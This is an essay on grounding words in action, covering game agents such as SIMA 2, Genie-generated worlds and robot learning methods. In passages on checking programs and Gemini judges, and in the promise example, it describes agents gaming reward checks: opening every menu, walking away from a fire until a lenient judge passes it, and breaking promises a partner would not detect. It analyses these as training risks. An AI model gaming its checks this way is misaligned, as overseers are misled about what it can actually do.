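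George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue that people understand abstract matters through metaphors from bodily experience, such as describing happiness as "up". If this were the whole explanation, damage to the brain's movement areas should disrupt understanding of words and metaphors that depend on movement. But *The experiential basis of concepts* cites evidence that patients with such damage can still understand them. It also cites an analysis of nearly 120 brain-imaging studies that found abstract meanings rely more on language, emotion and social associations. Bodily metaphors may still help people learn abstract words, even if adults no longer need them.

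The remaining possibility is that patterns in language are enough for learning abstract words. Language models are the best evidence for it, because they can discuss justice competently without having been treated unjustly. But Chlapanis and colleagues found that this competence depends on the task. On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models agreed with people 78.4% as much as people agreed with each other when the models rated the words, but only 31.8% as much when they listed whatever came to mind. Models without chatbot training were moderately closer to people, so that training seems to explain part of the gap.

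According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, most researchers now accept a hybrid view in which concepts draw on several kinds of experience and on representations not tied to any sense. This view is probably right, but it is hard to refute unless its proponents specify which source matters for which word.

Some of the evidence that could separate the theories comes from people who lack one of the sources. *Abstract Words as Social Tools* (Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues, 2021) considers deaf children and autistic people, among others. A deaf child who has little access to language in her first years still has feelings and a body like any other child's. If she later had more trouble with "fair" than with "cup", that would count against theories based only on emotion or bodily metaphor. It would not separate the social theory from the one based on language patterns, because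 she would have missed both conversation and the words in it.

*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) treats language models as a tool for separating what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute. Researchers could go further and train several copies of one model on the same text, giving one copy partners who object to its choices, another an internal state such as a falling battery level, and a third a body to move. They could then test all the copies on new situations involving the word "fair". If only the copy with partners improved, the theory that abstract words are learned through social interaction would gain support as an account of what such a model needs, though people might still learn the word differently.

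### Learning "promise" by acting

An agent could learn every word in the definition "to promise is to say that you will do something" from practice, but the definition also fits predictions such as "I'll probably be late," which aren't promises. A promise entitles the listener to hold the speaker to it, and an agent can't learn this in a room that contains only keys and boxes. It needs partners who make plans based on what it says and remember whether it followed through.

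Suppose the agent promises to bring a red key to a door, and its partner goes to wait there instead of looking for another key. A better-paid job then turns up. Keeping the promise costs the agent a reward of $c$ now, but if it breaks the promise, it loses the partner's help, which is worth $b$ in every later round. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, keeping the promise pays if

$$\gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma} > c.$$

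If $c = 1$, $b = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the partner's future help is worth 1.8, so RL should train the agent to bring the key. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the help is worth only 0.8, and RL should train the agent to break its promise. The choice of $\gamma$ would then determine whether the agent appears to understand promises.

An agent that always brings the key in training may still have learned a rule other than promising. The table compares promising with three such rules.

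| Situation | Forecast only | Protect reputation | Always do as announced | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better job turns up, and the partner would find out | takes the job | brings the key | brings the key | brings the key |
| A better job turns up, and the partner would never find out | takes the job | takes the job | brings the key | brings the key |
| A better job turns up, and the partner no longer wants the key | takes the job | takes the job | brings the key | takes the job |

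Training would have to include all three situations, just as an agent learning "red" has to encounter red things that are not keys. The agent should also receive promises, so that it learns when to rely on a partner's word and when to complain. The second situation is the hardest to teach, because a partner who never finds out that a promise was broken can't react. The simulator could impose a penalty, or people could watch recordings and mark the broken promise as wrong. In both cases the correction would come from someone outside the situation who already knows what a promise is.

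## Training in virtual worlds instead of the physical one

An agent would have to see many promises kept and broken to learn the word "promise", which would be hard to arrange with robots in a real building. Even simple phrases take a lot of practice. BabyAI's agents needed a minimum of about 2.2 million episodes of reinforcement learning to learn to put one object next to another. If a robot took 30 seconds for each attempt, it would need more than two years of continuous practice.

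Trainers can run many copies of a virtual world at once, sometimes much faster than real time, and an agent can fall off a roof there without breaking anything. They can also save a situation and return to it exactly, which suits methods such as GRPO that compare several attempts at the same task. In a physical room, somebody has to put the objects back between attempts. If a program runs the virtual world, it already records where objects are, so it can check with almost no computation whether a key is next to a box.

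Virtual worlds are easier to train in partly because they leave out much of the real one. In most video games, an avatar picks up a hammer when the player presses a button. The player can't feel the hammer's weight, and its handle is never greasy or worn. The other characters mostly follow a script. Pressing keys teaches an agent little about words for bodily movement, where text-trained models are weakest, but the agent has a better chance of grounding words for what things look like, where they are and what happens to them.

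### Simulators, games and generated worlds

Researchers built the BabyAI and Playhouse simulators by hand for their own experiments. Commercial games such as Minecraft are usually much richer, because studios spend years filling them with objects, menus and weather. More recently, researchers have begun to use worlds generated by a world model, a neural network that predicts what an environment will do after an action. In this case, it predicts the next image on the screen.

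| | Hand-built simulator | Commercial game | Generated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the next moment | Programmed rules | Programmed rules | A network's prediction |
| How trainers check success | A program reads the positions of objects | A program reads the screen, or people watch | A person or another model watches the video |
| Range of scenes | What the researchers built | What the studio built | Almost anything a prompt can describe |
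| How long a world lasts | As long as needed | As long as needed | A few minutes |

### How SIMA 2 learned to act

SIMA 2 is probably the most ambitious attempt to teach a language model to act in commercial games. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team described it in *SIMA 2* in December 2025. The earlier SIMA 1 followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of games. It had learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in the gameplay recordings it was trained on. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini that accepts text and images.

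SIMA 2 receives an instruction and recent images of the screen, but no hidden information about the game. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. It can also write replies to the user, or reasoning for its own use. GLAM's agent had a "pick up" command, whereas SIMA 2 has to learn which key picks things up in each game, and to bring the right object into view before pressing that key.

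Most of the training data came from people playing in ten worlds, seven of them commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. These descriptions may not match what the player was trying to do. For example, someone who wandered up to a hut without meaning to might later write that they went to the hut. Other participants worked in pairs, as in the Playhouse, with a setter giving instructions to a solver, so the instruction always came before the action. The team cut the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each and trained the model to produce the players' key presses.

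Players do not write down their thoughts, so these recordings contain no reasoning for the agent to copy. The team had the larger model Gemini Pro add thoughts and dialogue to a relatively small number of good recordings, based on what was on the screen and what the player did next. The added thoughts are only plausible guesses at what the player was thinking. The team calls the results bridge data because they connect language with low-level actions. The examples also include moments when the player does nothing, so that the agent learns to stop once it has finished.

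RL followed this copying stage. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. The team collected tasks by putting people into random game states and asking them to suggest things to do nearby. It also ran the checking programs over recordings of human play. When a program detected that a player had reached a goal, the team made a new task by pairing that goal with a saved state from around the same time. It then removed tasks that people could not finish within the time limit. Some tasks consisted of a question about a screenshot, with a reward for the right answer.

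Commercial games rarely give other programs access to the locations of their objects. The checking programs therefore rely on certain words or colours on the screen, or on which keys the agent pressed. This limits the tasks to those that leave such a trace. An agent can also succeed by accident, for example by opening every menu until it reaches the right one. To make this harder in its tests, the team required the words to stay on the screen for several seconds. In some tests the agent also failed if it did too much after reaching the goal.

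### What the training added

Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time on the programmatic tests in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, although the team had put considerable effort into the prompts. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players who had the same time limits. Some of those limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat, such as hunting a deer that runs away.

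SIMA Team concludes that the ability to act does not emerge from training on text and images at the present scale. The figures support this fairly well for the Gemini models of 2025, since a small model with practice did far better than a large one without it. They are weaker evidence of how well a model understands words, because a model may know which object is the hammer and still fail by turning the camera too far.

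When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote in its reasoning that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. Knowing from text that ripe tomatoes are red was enough to connect a new description with something on the screen. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its recordings of play came only with English. GLAM's agent could do almost nothing in French. The difference could be because Gemini is far better at these languages than Flan-T5 was, or because SIMA 2 can work out in writing what an instruction means. However, these are selected examples, without success rates.

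The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had kept out of training, Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. The Minecraft test had 50 categories of task, with 15 starting situations for each. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 categories, while SIMA 1 managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 may have failed from many of the starting situations in those 26 categories, so its overall success rate may be lower than 52%. In ASKA, SIMA 1 had trouble recognising a campfire because it looked different from the ones in its training. SIMA 2 noticed a shape in the distance, wrote that it might be a campfire, walked over and reported that it had found one. This is a good sign of direct grounding, because the agent applied the word to something whose exact appearance was new to it.

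People who had never played these games also struggled with them. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the time on 25 of the ASKA tasks. The team measured only first attempts because people learned so quickly that they were no longer real beginners after two or three tasks. It warns against reading too much into the comparison with the agents, because people mostly ran out of time, while the agents explored badly. The beginners also had only a short written guide, whereas Gemini had presumably been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. ASKA has been on sale only since June 2024, so it is the better test of how an agent performs in an unfamiliar world.

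### Practice without human demonstrations

RL in the training games depended on tasks and checking programs that people prepared. To let SIMA 2 learn in a new game without this preparation, the team used Gemini to set tasks and judge the results.

One copy of Gemini looks at the current situation and gives the agent, SIMA 2, an instruction that it can probably carry out, such as "Gather the berries". Another copy watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the process repeats. The model that sets tasks can also receive the agent's results, so that it can focus on tasks the agent does badly.

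The team first tried the scoring on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA. At first, SIMA 2 reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it reached 50 points on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours. It learned to find a rain collector and put out a campfire without a human demonstration of either task in that game.

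These scores come from the same judge that supplied the rewards, so they are not independent evidence. The comparison with people is especially doubtful because the judge deducts points for unnecessary actions, and a human player may like to look around. A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, is more convincing. After training, the team gave the agent instructions by hand to see how far it could advance in the game. Within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. Whether a player can build a shelter depends on ASKA's rules, so generous scoring by the judge can't explain this result.

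People still had a part in this. SIMA 2 first learned to play from recordings they had produced. They also wrote the judge's prompt, adjusting it until the judge's scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos, and chose which kinds of skill the task-setting model should focus on.

A wrong judge would do most harm while a skill is still rare. Suppose the instruction is to put out a campfire. The agent does so in a share $p$ of its attempts, and in a share $q$ it just walks away until the fire is off the screen. If the judge passes every real success, but also passes a share $f$ of the attempts in which the agent walked away, then the share of approved attempts that are real successes is

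$$\frac{p}{p + qf}.$$

With $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.2$ and $f = 0.25$, this is one half. The judge correctly rejects three quarters of the attempts in which the agent walks away, but half of the behaviour it approves is still wrong. An agent that learned from these approvals might come to treat "extinguish" as meaning "get away from". Luo and colleagues' robot opened more wrong drawers the longer it trained, which shows that this can happen in practice.

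Using Gemini in all three roles adds the risk of shared errors, which are harder to notice. If Gemini mistook a water barrel for a rain collector, the first copy could ask for the rain collector, the agent could go to the barrel, and the second copy could give it full marks. Occasional checks by people, or by programs that read the game's messages, would catch some of these errors.

### What SIMA 2 lost

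Training a language model on key presses can damage what it learned before. Earlier researchers cited by SIMA Team found that training on actions alone could wipe out a model's ability to hold a conversation. The team therefore mixed recordings of gameplay with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, then compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three tests. The table shows each change in score as a percentage of the original model's score.

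| Test | After copying | After copying and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls these losses minor, which seems to understate them. A model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would now answer about 48% correctly. Tan and colleagues' model, which kept its original parameters, lost at most about a tenth on any test, though the model, tests and task were all different. The RL stage is less clearly responsible than the copying, since the mathematics score recovered somewhat while the other two fell further.

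The losses matter for grounding too, because an agent that forgot what colour tomatoes are would no longer find the right house. Questions about tomatoes are much easier than those in GPQA, though, and SIMA 2 evidently kept a lot of everyday knowledge. For harder reasoning, the team had an unmodified Gemini Pro watch the game and periodically send SIMA 2 instructions. Together, the two models built a campfire from a complicated diagram and obeyed the instruction "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", for example by moving left when the user said right. This arrangement leaves the larger model undamaged, but acting in the games had changed only SIMA 2's parameters.

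### Worlds that a network generates

The number of suitable games is limited, and each one needs a licence and its own checking programs. To get around this, Google DeepMind (2024) proposed Genie 2, which generates a playable 3D world from a single image. The company presented it as an endless supply of training environments. Its successor, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), generates a scene from a user's written description, at 24 frames per second, while the user moves around in it. The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character.

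Genie 3 computes each image from the description, the images so far and the latest action, without a map or 3D model of the scene. If a player turns away from a tree and back, the tree is still there only because the network uses the earlier images. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, this visual memory reaches back about a minute, and a world stays largely consistent for a few minutes.

SIMA Team used Genie 3 for an experiment that a fixed set of games would not have allowed. The model generated realistic city scenes, where SIMA 2 practised tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and natural scenes for testing. Gemini scored the attempts as before. After training, SIMA 2 scored higher on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher on most of the nature tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had practised only in cities.

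This suggests that practice in generated worlds can carry over to worlds of a different kind. But the experiment was small and consisted almost entirely of walking to things. Genie 3 gives agents few other actions, so they could practise the words "lollipop" and "mushroom" there but hardly "open" or "extinguish". The scores also couldn't be confirmed by anything like ASKA's shelter, since one network generated the mushroom and another judged whether the agent had reached it.

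Researchers had trained agents inside learned models before. In one common method, which Hafner and colleagues used in *Dream to Control* (2020), the agent acts in an ordinary environment, a model learns from the results to predict that environment, and the agent practises on the predictions. The agent then returns to the environment to collect more data. If the model wrongly predicted that a door would open, the agent walks into the door and the model can learn from the mistake. A candy store generated by Genie 3 has no original environment to return to, so its errors can be found only by comparing it with actual shops.

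### Drift, memory and missing text

The known errors of these worlds mostly come from generating them image by image. Small mistakes accumulate, because each new image builds on the earlier ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as a key that disappears. At 24 images per second, the chance of getting through a minute without one is

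$$0.9999^{1440} \approx 0.87.$$

It is about 0.75 for two minutes and about 0.0002 for an hour. Building a shelter in ASKA was a roughly hour-long task for SIMA 2.

*Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's page about Genie 3, promises environments that "can handle sustained interaction without degrading", but gives the limit as a few minutes rather than hours. According to the page, Genie 3 also does not reproduce actual places accurately, has difficulty with interactions between several independent characters, and often produces legible writing only if the user included the words in the description. The lack of legible writing is a serious weakness for training agents, because they can use on-screen text to learn what to do. When SIMA 2 played The Gunk, another game it had not trained on, it worked out how to use an unfamiliar suction tool from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen.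 The programs that check success in commercial games also depend on on-screen text.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version of Genie in October 2026. It adds sound, more realistic physics and more natural human movement. It also keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like* (Gangwar, 2026). DeepMind had given a figure of a few minutes for Genie 3, so the doubling seems to be relative to Genie 3's trial version. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, makes that comparison. DeepMind had opened a public prototype to subscribers in the United States in January, as *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) explains.

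Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift in Genie 4. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a player who walks round a corner of a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. How much this affects an agent that is learning words depends on the word. The agent can probably still learn "tower", since the new tower looks like a tower too. But it can't learn what "the key you dropped" or "behind the sofa" means in a world where things vanish while it is looking elsewhere.

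Genie 4 also relies on a language model to keep events in order. Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a request into steps, observes the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and changes the steps if the user intervenes. If a stove catches fire, for instance, smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should turn on, and then the people in the kitchen should react. A Google research director expects more of these "hybrid world models", with Gemini writing code and text for Genie to simulate (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds*, 2026).

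This should make the worlds more coherent, but the corrections an agent gets there come from models rather than from the things themselves. If an agent throws water on burning oil in such a kitchen, what happens next depends on what Gemini and Genie 4 have learned about burning oil from text and recordings. The agent gets a vivid lesson without a real fire if the models are right, but otherwise it learns to use "extinguish" in a way that fits only the generated kitchen. It may still learn something that text alone did not teach it, because it has to find the pan and pick a moment to act, but it can't learn the truth about fire where the models have it wrong.

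Google says that training and testing agents in more lifelike worlds brings their use in the physical world closer. *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, an October 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, replies that a convincing fake world does not prove that an AI understands the real one. That is true, but a training world only has to be accurate about what the agent is practising. Demonstration videos are a poor way to check this.

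### Many worlds or well-chosen ones

Other developers have tried to produce environments in large numbers by using programs, rather than an image-generating network, to track what happens. *Agent-World* has roughly 2,000 such environments for agents that use software tools. The programs keep an exact record of the state, which makes results easy to check. However, the environments contain nothing to look at or pick up, so they are little help in grounding words like "red" or "key".

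The flexibility of generated worlds could be more useful than their number. A designer who suspects that an agent takes "red" to mean "red key" can ask Genie for a room with a red ball and a blue key, and then for the same pair in a garage, a garden and a snowstorm. Building these by hand would take far longer. But nothing inside Genie records that the ball is red, so a person or another model has to check that each room contains what the designer asked for. If that model also judges the agent, it must be able to distinguish a key from a red key.

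## Moving from virtual worlds to physical robots

SIMA 2 picks up a hammer in a game by pressing a key, whereas a physical robot has to reach for the hammer, close its fingers round the handle and grip tightly enough to lift it. Practice on a robot can therefore teach a model about the kind of movement it learns least about from text, but the practice has to happen in real time and risks breaking things.

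### From an instruction to motor commands

Developers usually make a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training a vision-language model on recordings of robots until it can produce movements. Google's RT-2 did this in 2023 by turning movements into tokens, which a language model can already predict. OpenVLA, a later open-source model, uses the same method. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this way of training VLAs.

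The recipe divides the range of each number in a command, such as how far the hand moves sideways, into 256 equal bins. If the range runs from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and a movement of 2 centimetres to the right falls into bin 179. OpenVLA uses the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary to represent these bins. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, and predicts one such token for each number in the command. The robot moves, the camera supplies a new image, and the model predicts again. Because the training data are recordings, training the model by next-token prediction is a form of behavioural cloning.

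Newer models often generate movements differently. One example is π∗0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A network with 4 billion parameters receives images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first writes the next step as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network, the action expert, then generates a short sequence of commands for both arms, at 50 commands per second.

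The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, a program mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\omega$:

$$a_\eta = \eta\, a + (1-\eta)\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps. This helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would run into the cup, whereas one that starts from noise can settle on either side.

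Amin and colleagues prevent the action expert's errors from changing the larger network, but they also train that network to predict the same movements as tokens. Data from the robot can therefore change the parameters that process the words "coffee cup", which did not happen in SayCan. Such training may damage what the model learned from text, as it did with SIMA 2. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) keeps questions about images in the training data to try to prevent this, with a tenth of the weight given to predicting movements.

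### What Gemini Robotics 2 can do

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control an entire humanoid robot. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), someone asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. With a five-fingered hand, it can also tie knots and seal a plastic bag. A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, divides longer tasks into steps, checks progress and can coordinate several robots.

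Parada says that the hand has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways of moving, and that tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Parada also acknowledges that the robots need to move faster. The demonstrations show that the system can do these tasks, but Parada gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often it fails.

A smaller model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. This supports Incao and colleagues' distinction between grounding to an environment and grounding to a body. The model doesn't have to relearn what a watering can is, only how to pick one up with a different pair of arms. But without success rates, it is hard to tell how well it learns this from 200 examples.

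### Why skills learned in simulation fail on hardware

Developers would need far fewer recordings if robots could learn in a simulator and then use the same skills on hardware. The difficulty is that the same action can have different results in the two. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines this gap as the mismatch between

$$x_{t+1}^{\text{sim}} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+1}^{\text{real}} = f_{\text{real}}(x_t, u_t),$$

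where $x_t$ is the present situation, $u_t$ is the command, and $e$ contains the simulator's settings, such as the mass of an object.

Friction is one source of error. To hold a mug of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least $mg/2\mu$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. For a 400-gram mug, this is about 3.9 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.5, but 6.5 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.3. A robot that learned to press with 5 newtons in a simulation where $\mu$ is 0.5 would drop a real mug if $\mu$ is actually 0.3.

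Contact is also hard to simulate, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a finger slides past an edge or catches on it. Delay can cause errors too. If a hand moves at 30 centimetres per second and the latest camera image is a tenth of a second old, the hand is 3 centimetres from where it appears to be. Real cameras also produce glare, blur and colours that a simulator may not reproduce.

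An extract from a paper on the robot-learning method TRANSIC, reposted by HackerNoon, gives examples of what can go wrong. One robot hovered near a light bulb without ever reaching it. Another bent its gripper by holding it too low while pushing a tabletop. A third was about to let go of a bulb that would have fallen and broken. TRANSIC fixes such problems by learning from people's corrections while the robot is working.

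A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training. If friction changes from one episode to the next, the robot can't depend on a single value and may learn to grip firmly enough for all of them. The blog post *Moravec's paradox* calls this crucial for moving skills out of simulation, but points out that it makes a robot robust rather than able to learn as it goes. For example, a robot that has learned a grip firm enough for every mug might still crush a paper cup.

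A robot can also learn to estimate the conditions it is in. In a method taught in a Stanford (2026) robotics course, a "teacher" policy learns to walk in simulation with access to facts such as the friction of the ground. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent data from the robot's joints and motion sensors. The robot's legs move differently on slippery ground than on dry ground, so the student can adjust without a direct measurement of the friction.

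Instead of varying the settings widely, developers can fit them to recordings of the real robot:

$$\hat e = \arg\min_e \sum_t \left\| f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e) - x_{t+1}^{\text{real}} \right\|^2.$$

This chooses the settings that best reproduce what happened, but it can't add anything the simulator leaves out, such as a cable that pulls on the arm. Perfect physics may not be necessary, though. *Discussion and Open Problems*, a page on the gap between simulation and reality, argues that reducing the difference in a robot's performance between the two matters more in practice than reducing the difference in physics.

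The remaining option is to practise on the robot itself, where friction and delay are real rather than simulated. In 2022, a four-legged robot learned to walk this way in 20 minutes, according to Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds*, though its designers had carefully restricted the movements it could try. Practice is harder to arrange for a robot that handles objects because, as researchers at USC point out, it lacks the rewards and easy resets that a simulator provides.

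### How π∗0.6 learned from practice

Amin and colleagues trained π∗0.6 on real robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Their method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who take over when the robot makes a mistake.

The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, and then on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempts that task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, that total is minus the number of steps left.

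The change in this estimate shows whether a stretch of movement helped. Over $N$ steps, its advantage is

$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the estimated value given the observation at time $t$. Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. One second, or 50 steps, later, the robot has locked the coffee holder into the machine and the prediction is 900. The advantage is $-50 - 900 + 1000$, or 50, so the movement saved time. If the robot had fumbled and the prediction had risen to 1,020, the advantage would have been −70.

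A program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. The model then learns to predict the recorded movements given this label, so it trains on both good and bad movements but learns to tell them apart. When the robot works, the input always contains "Advantage: positive", so the model produces the kind of movement that had this label in training. Movements from human corrections always count as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts do not correct consistently.

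The model learns by copying, but the results of its own actions help determine which examples it should follow. In the comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts, this method achieved a much higher throughput (successes per hour) than PPO, the algorithm that trained GLAM, did on the same data.

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | 50% higher throughput, success above 90% |
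| Assemble and label boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |

On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the model's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate compared with training on demonstrations alone. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues tested with button-up shirts. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. These are strong results for cloth, liquids and cardboard, which are hard to simulate, but people still had to label the attempts, supply corrections and reset the scene, and each task needed its own specialised version of the model.

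A later model removed the last of these limits. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a single general model on demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings from π∗0.6's practice. They labelled the recordings with their speed, quality and mistakes, then asked the model for fast, high-quality, faultless movements when the robot worked. The general model matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 on their own tasks, and had a higher throughput at folding varied laundry and building boxes. Removing either the recordings of robots working on their own or the labels from training made it perform worse. One robot's practice can therefore help a model that did not practise itself, provided that the model can distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

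π0.7 also folded shirts with a larger pair of arms for which it had no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced operators using those arms for this task for the first time. Ai and colleagues report that success is often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

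In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to other developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. After four days of this, one robot had learned to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. This feedback is slower and less direct than RECAP's because the failures guide the people who collect the data. The company gives no success rates.

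### Where should robots practise?

Researchers disagree about how to make robots reliable at many more tasks. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argued in November 2026 that robots will follow the same path as language models, which developers trained first on huge amounts of text, then on selected examples, and finally with reinforcement learning (RL). RL made the models less likely to be confidently wrong. Vedder thinks robotics is still in the first two stages, and that people can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task. He is highly confident that the solution will be to build conventional simulations from real scenes, train robots in them with RL, and transfer what they learn to physical robots.

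Vedder is right that human corrections are hard to scale. π∗0.6 used 720 corrected attempts to learn boxes alone. But the comparison with language models has a weak point. A mathematics problem is the same in training and in use, whereas a simulated shirt only approximates a real one. His own colleagues have so far got their best results with shirts by practising on real ones. (Vedder is also an author of *π0.7*, which mentions RL by the robot itself as a direction for future work.)

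Other researchers expect more from learned world models, the kind of network behind Genie 3. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that when real trials are slow or expensive, an agent should practise in a model learned from real-world data. Such a model can learn from videos how cloth moves, without anyone writing the equations, but it can also make errors that programmed rules would prevent.

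World models can also control a robot directly. VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera, predicts a short video of the task and turns it into movements, so errors in the video lead to wrong movements. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports that VPP2 succeeded 58.5% of the time on ten kinds of task with real arms, without further training on those tasks, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The figures come from Robotera, and π0.5 is two generations older than π0.7.

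VPP2 also led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, with a success rate of 32.26%. By December 2026, another world model had passed it with 36.05, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The leading model still fails nearly two thirds of the time. These rankings suggest that predicting video is a good basis for control, but they are weaker evidence about where robots should practise.

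Physical practice has the best published results on long household and factory tasks, but it is impractical when one attempt takes months. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) studied one such task, growing wheat, in a simulator that covers a 241-day season. They used several copies of the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. One summarised measurements of the weather, soil and crop, another chose whether to water or fertilise, a third checked the amount, and a fourth reviewed the results and advised the others. None was trained for the task.

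For comparison, Kaushik and colleagues trained an agent with PPO in one simulated field. There, the language models' yield was 4,152 kilograms per hectare, or 69% of the PPO agent's 5,976. When the researchers changed the location, soil and weather, the language models' yield rose to 6,519, while the PPO agent's fell to 110. The language models' use of water and of each fertiliser was also less than 28% of the PPO agent's.

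The PPO agent's collapse is unsurprising, since it had trained with only one location, soil type and year's weather. An agent trained in varied fields might have done much better, so the experiment doesn't show that language models generally adapt better than RL. But it shows that knowledge from text can help with a slow process that an agent has little chance to practise. In one case, the reviewer noticed that potassium levels had risen after a treatment, and the next decision was to add nitrogen instead. The language models used such results only within the season, because their parameters never changed. The wheat was simulated, so it is unknown how the models would cope with faulty sensors or a blocked pipe.

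Developers can combine these routes, and a sensible choice probably depends on the skill. Simulation suits walking, because real falls are expensive and simulated ground is easy to vary. Real practice seems more useful for tasks involving shirts and coffee, at least until simulators model them better. Vedder may be right about the long run, but his case rests more on the history of language models than on results from robots.

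### Better movements or better understanding?

In the clearest comparison of copying with trial and error for a VLA, Liu, Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA in simulation to put an object into a container. One version copied 16,000 demonstrations, the point beyond which more demonstrations no longer helped. Another learned by trial and error with PPO, earning a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. The two did about equally well on familiar objects and tables, but the PPO version did 42.6% better on unfamiliar ones.

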